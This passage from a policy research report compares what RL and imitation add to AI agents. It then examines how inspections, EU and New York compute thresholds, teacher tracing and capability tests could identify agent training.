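The RL-trained model is far more useful to someone who runs it once, but the original can solve a wider range of tasks. Yue and co-authors concluded that RL mostly makes a model more likely to produce correct solutions it could already find. They also found that distillation from a stronger teacher could give a model reasoning it didn't have before. On this evidence, the slogan is partly backwards, because imitation can add abilities that RL mostly doesn't.

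Others dispute the measure because, with enough attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck or through bad reasoning. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Hou and colleagues summarize the replies. Wen and co-authors counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that RL did extend what a model could solve. Liu and co-authors found that long RL runs uncovered strategies the original model couldn't reach. Sun and co-authors found that RL-trained models could combine learned skills in new ways but remained weak on tasks that needed a very different approach.

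Guessing is a smaller problem for agents, since a random patch almost never passes a good test. The way RL works also gives some support to Yue and co-authors' view. A task provides no training signal when every attempt in its group fails, which happened for about 40% of the TMax tasks that came up in training.

But the set of tasks a model can learn from may grow during training. Suppose a task has five stages and the model gets through each one 10% of the time. It will finish the whole task about once in 100,000 attempts, too rarely for any realistic test to detect. If RL on shorter tasks raises its success rate at each stage to 90%, it will finish the long task 59% of the time. For practical purposes, the model can now do a task it couldn't do before, even though it could already complete each stage occasionally.

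The Minecraft player seems to be a real case of this, since it rarely made a crafting table after cloning online video but usually made an iron pickaxe after further cloning and RL. So RL can create the ability to complete whole tasks, even if it does so mostly by making existing steps reliable and combining them. This also fits the Salesforce hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

### How large the remaining gap is

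The next table compares stronger models trained with RL (almost certainly, in Claude's case) to the best agents whose developers used no RL. Every agent in the second column still learned partly from the output of models that had probably been trained with RL.

| Benchmark and harness | Best without RL of its own | Score | RL-trained model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Terminus-2 for the first model) | OpenThinkerAgent-32B, 2026 | 26.2% | GLM-5, over 700B, 2026 | 46.1% |
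| SWE-bench Verified (OpenCode) | Nemotron 3.5 Super, experimental version, 120B, 2026 | 65.8% | Nemotron 3.5 Super, released version, 120B, 2026 | 71.1% |
| OSWorld-Verified (100 steps) | OpenCUA-72B, 2025 | 45.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, size undisclosed, 2025 | 61.4% |

The gaps to today's leading agents are larger than these, because developers have since released stronger models than those in the right-hand columns. Faulty tests and memorized fixes also make scores near the top of SWE-bench Verified hard to compare.

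The same-model experiments give a rough estimate of how much of the gap on Terminal-Bench, about 20 points, comes from the training method. RL added 9.1 points to Qwen3.5-9B on the similar Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 3.3 points to the Salesforce agent after SFT. If RL added between 3.3 and 9.1 points to OpenThinkerAgent-32B, it would close between a sixth and a half of the gap. The rest could come from model size, the base model and the training data. This estimate assumes that gains in points carry over from one model to another, which may well be wrong.

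The base model alone can make a large difference. The TMax version of Qwen3.5-9B, trained with RL, scored 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and beat OpenThinkerAgent-32B, which is more than three times its size. But it also started from a model that was already a much better agent. Before RL, Qwen3.5-9B scored 20.5% on version 2.1, while Qwen3-32B, the base of OpenThinkerAgent-32B, scored 7.5% on version 2.0.

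On the other two benchmarks, differences in size and data could explain anything from a small part of the gap to all of it. The released Nemotron model had different SFT data as well as RL, so we can't tell how much each contributed to its 5.3-point lead. On OSWorld-Verified, OpenCUA scored 10 points higher at 72B than at 32B, partly because of extra trajectories from o3. Further improvements in size and data might close most of the 16-point gap between OpenCUA-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but nobody has trained OpenCUA-72B further with RL, so we don't know how much that would add.

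## What an inspection would find in each case

Suppose inspectors visit a developer and examine the training runs behind one model, looking only for RL on agent tasks. The table shows what they would find for each of ten ways to produce a working agent.

| Route | Who made the attempts | Environments and verifiers | Rollouts during training | What the training record shows | Where RL took place |
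|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA, OpenThinkerAgent-32B | open-weight teachers | environments only | no | SFT on a file of trajectories | in the teachers, probably |
| SWE-smith's student | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | both | no | SFT on attempts that passed tests | in Claude, almost certainly |
| Nvidia's experimental models before RL | many teacher models | environments, verifiers unclear | no | next-token prediction on mixed data, then SFT | in the SFT teacher, probably |
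| Plain on-policy distillation | the student | environments only | yes | a teacher's scores for each token, no task reward | often in the teachers |
| Fine-tuning on a model's own successes | the model itself | both | between rounds | SFT on a filtered file | nowhere, unless filtering counts |
| Merging other developers' agents | nobody at this stage | neither | no | no training run | in some of the donors |
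| SFT on Claude's saved replies | Claude | environments, sometimes a customer's | no | SFT on a file of replies | in Claude, almost certainly |
| RL on Claude's grades | the student | environments, with Claude as verifier | yes | rewards for the student's attempts | at the developer, and in Claude |
| OpenCUA-72B | people, and o3 for 8,000 trajectories | mostly people's own computers | no | SFT on screenshots, actions and reasoning | in Claude and o3, very probably |
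| FDM-1 | people | neither | no | prediction of the next action in screen video | none reported |

### Visible, partly visible and missed

Inspectors would clearly see only one of these routes, RL on Claude's grades. Even then, they couldn't identify Claude's role from the reward numbers alone.

Inspectors would find rollouts but no task reward in on-policy distillation. In fine-tuning on a model's own successes, they would find rollouts between runs of ordinary SFT. Whether either method counts as RL depends on where the rule draws the line between imitation and RL.

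Inspectors at ByteDance or DeepSeek would find the reinforcement learning used to train the specialist models only if they looked beyond the final merging or distillation step.

Inspectors would find no RL on the other seven routes. Usually this is because another company did the RL, but if Standard Intelligence's account of FDM-1 is complete, that model was trained without any RL.

The records would still contain plenty of evidence of agent training. Shen and colleagues trained SERA with a standard fine-tuning program, in three passes over sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. The same settings would suit a chat assistant, but the data file would show tool calls, their results and a finished patch. Nvidia's trajectories are just as easy to recognize, because Singhal and colleagues kept each harness's instructions and tool definitions in the recordings. They also put the recordings in a chat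 format, while leaving the rest of the mid-training data in its natural form.

### How much computation SERA took

Many rules use the amount of computation, rather than the training method, to decide which models they cover. The 40 GPU-days of data generation and training that it took SERA to match DeepSWE come to 960 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 can in theory do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the total is

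960 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ operations

This is about 1/7,000 of 10²⁵, the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If we assume the chip ran at 50% of its top speed, it would be about 1/6,000. The most expensive run in the researchers' cost table, with 16,000 trajectories, comes to about 2.1 × 10²¹.

RL on this scale would also fall below the threshold. At the same speed, DeepSWE's 9,180 H100-hours come to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/760 of the threshold.

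But SERA built on models that had already been trained. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen 3-32B on about 36 trillion tokens, which gives 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations. GLM-4.5-Air uses about 12 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 23 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 1.7 × 10²⁴. For GLM-4.6, the teacher of the main SERA model, the table uses the estimate for the full-size GLM-4.5, about 4.4 × 10²⁴, on the assumption that both took the same computation to train.

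| What is counted | Operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | at most 2 × 10²⁰ | 0.002% |
| Fine-tuning and generating the trajectories | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.014% |
| The same, plus training the base model | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 69% |
| The same, plus training GLM-4.5-Air | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 86% |
| The same, with GLM-4.6 as the teacher instead | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 113% |

Depending on what a regulator counts, SERA is either 50,000 times below the threshold or slightly above it. The last two rows are too close to the threshold to tell which side they fall on.

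One argument for counting the teacher's training computation is that the student's new skill came from the teacher. But Zhipu AI trained GLM-4.5-Air once, and any number of students can learn from it. If every student's total included that training, a weekend project could cross the threshold because of computation someone else did a year earlier.

### New York's abandoned distillation clause

Laws in New York and the EU handle this question differently, but both use computation to help decide which developers have duties such as publishing safety information and reporting serious incidents. Neither law bans agents.

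New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally included a clause on distillation, which was removed before the act took effect. The first printed bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as any model made "by applying knowledge distillation" to one of them. Knowledge distillation meant any supervised technique that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

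Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of the act in December 2025. By then the clause applied only if the distillation used more than $5 million of computation, according to the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the clause, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

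The replacement text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The new text will take effect on January 1, 2027. A nearly identical definition has been in force in California since January 2026.

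So New York won't treat a model as a frontier model just because it learned from one. It will count the training of the model a student started from, but not the training of the student's teacher. The definition also treats fine-tuning and RL alike, so it covers the fine-tuning that an RL-only inspection would miss. For SERA this makes no difference, because even the largest total in the table is about a ninth of 10²⁶.

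The amended act is less clear about a small developer that fine-tunes somebody else's very large model. The computing power counted toward the resulting model includes the original training run. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and the small developer has used hardly any. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

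Keeping the distillation clause wouldn't have brought in SERA either. Its $1,920 of computation was about 2,600 times below the $5 million minimum, and its teachers probably took far too little computation to be frontier models themselves. The clause was a better fit for the alleged copying of Claude by large companies, although it had several gaps there too:

- It required the teacher to be larger than the student, while DeepSeek's specialist teachers are usually the same size as theirs.
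- It covered only supervised techniques, which would seem to leave out RL on another model's grades.
- At least as first printed, it covered only direct students of a model that met the 10²⁶ test. A student of a student was outside it.

### What the EU counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are more detailed. As a general rule, they ask developers to count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but they list exceptions, several of which matter for imitation.

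| Computation | Counts toward the 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | no |
| Training weights that the developer starts from or merges | yes |
| Training the "parent model(s) used in distillation" | no |
| Training a reward model | no |

For distillation from private data, the EU therefore counts the computation used to generate the teacher's answers, but not the computation used to train the teacher. If Yang and colleagues had kept SWE-smith's trajectories private, all of Claude's attempts would have counted, including the ones they discarded. Ai2 published SERA's trajectories, so generating them wouldn't count. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text.

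Generating data usually takes little computation compared with training a large model, so including it rarely changes the outcome. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. If each exchange involved 10,000 tokens and Claude used 100 billion parameters per token (both guesses), the total would be about 3 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of the threshold. Alibaba couldn't calculate the real figure because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size.

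The guidelines also treat merging and distillation very differently, even when they serve the same purpose. ByteDance averaged the weights of its specialists, so all the training behind those weights would count. DeepSeek distilled its specialists into one model, and the exception for parent models seems to leave out their training, including the RL. It's hard to see why the choice of technique would change the finished model's risk.

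Under these rules, SERA's total would be about 69% of the threshold, almost all of it from training the base model, Qwen 3-32B. But Ai2 would probably not take on the legal duties of the base model's developer, because the guidelines set separate computation thresholds for people who modify existing models, and SERA's whole computation budget was about one five-thousandth of that used to train Qwen 3-32B.

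The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission expects the list of exceptions to change as the technology does. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the law.

### Defining the regulated act by data and result

A rule against building autonomous agents could avoid naming an algorithm by covering any training on records of multi-step action, or on scores for such action, that produces a capable general-purpose agent. It would apply whether the records came from a model or from people, and whether the developer used SFT or RL. The rule would also need to cover agents made by merging model weights, since merging involves no training data.

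New York's old clause worked partly this way, because it referred to both a larger model's output and the student's capabilities. But "similar or equivalent capabilities" is too vague to apply without a test. For example, SERA-32B scored about 11 points below GLM-4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as similar.

A rule based on training data alone could cover almost every commercial assistant, including many that supporters of "Tool AI" would want to keep, because ordinary assistants also train on tool-use records. A chatbot that looks up the weather or searches the web was probably trained on thousands of them.

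The rule could set a minimum length for the records. Some of Nvidia's trajectories have a single model turn and others have more than fifty. Those extremes are easy to tell apart, but records of intermediate length are harder to classify, and any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary. Short records can also help to build an agent: AgentFounder's developers trained on plans and first tool calls that nobody had executed. It would be more sensible to treat the data as a reason to test a model than as proof of a violation.

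The other drawback is the number of people such a rule would cover. Far more people could repeat SERA's training, which costs about $2,000, than could run RL on agent tasks. A regulator could exempt small developers and universities, as New York does in different ways, but that would put many of the people who find imitation most attractive outside the rule.

### Tracing teachers and ancestors

Regulators could also require a developer to name every model whose weights it started from or merged, and every model whose outputs, token probabilities or grades it used in training. This would lead inspectors from SERA to Zhipu AI and the RL behind the GLM models, and from OpenCUA to Claude.

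This should be a small burden for a careful developer. Shen and colleagues published their base model, teachers and data though no law required it. The EU already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the same document could include a list of teachers.

Checking the list would be much harder. A developer that names Claude as a teacher can't say how Anthropic trained Claude. A regulator may have no authority over a teacher's developer in another country. And when a developer denies having used a teacher, as Moonshot did in July, the regulator may need account records that only the teacher's developer holds.

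There is also no natural place to stop tracing a model's ancestors. GLM-4.5-Air learned from specialist models before it taught SERA, and new base models train on web text partly written by other models. If the rule covered every model with an RL-trained ancestor, it would cover nearly every recent language model.

A workable rule would probably cover models that the developer deliberately used, but not text it happened to collect from the web. It could go back one or two generations of teachers. Even a complete record of every generation wouldn't show whether a model is a capable agent, since a student can learn very little from an excellent teacher. FDM-1 might have no RL-trained teachers in any generation and still operate a computer well.

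### Testing the finished model

Inspectors could instead put the finished model in a harness, give it long tasks and measure how well it performs. This test deserves more weight than the other two remedies because it works for all ten routes, including merging and FDM-1.

The EU guidelines usually treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations, but they already make an exception for models below that level that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on criteria other than the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

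A test of agency would need its own threshold, because there is no sharp line between agents and tools. Qwen 3-32B already solved about a quarter of SWE-bench Verified before its SERA training, so it would count as an agent if the passing score were zero. A passing score of 50% would narrowly exclude SERA-32B at the shorter context length.

The main objection is that tests can make a model look weaker than it is. A short context can hide much of an agent's ability, as it did with Devstral-Small-2. SERA is also very sensitive to its harness. Shen and colleagues had to match details as small as the spacing in tool results and the format of directory listings. When these details don't match, SERA can get stuck in a loop, repeatedly checking an edit it has already made correctly. An inspector who used a harness unfamiliar to SERA might conclude that it was barely an agent.

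Testers can reduce this problem by using several harnesses, including the developer's own, and by allowing the longest context the model supports. They should also treat the result as a minimum. Random variation matters less unless a model is near the threshold. Across 78 sets of three runs, Shen and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points. They estimate that it takes about two runs to confirm a difference of three points and about fifteen to confirm a difference of one point.

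A test also measures the model only as it is on the day of the test. Somebody could later download a model that passed as a tool and fine-tune it into an agent, which is roughly what Ai2 did with Qwen 3-32B. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the testers could do the same fine-tuning themselves and test the result. SERA's costs suggest that this would add about $2,000 to the cost of testing a 32B model, less if the testers reused public trajectories, and more for larger models. They would need to finish before the developer published the weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards.
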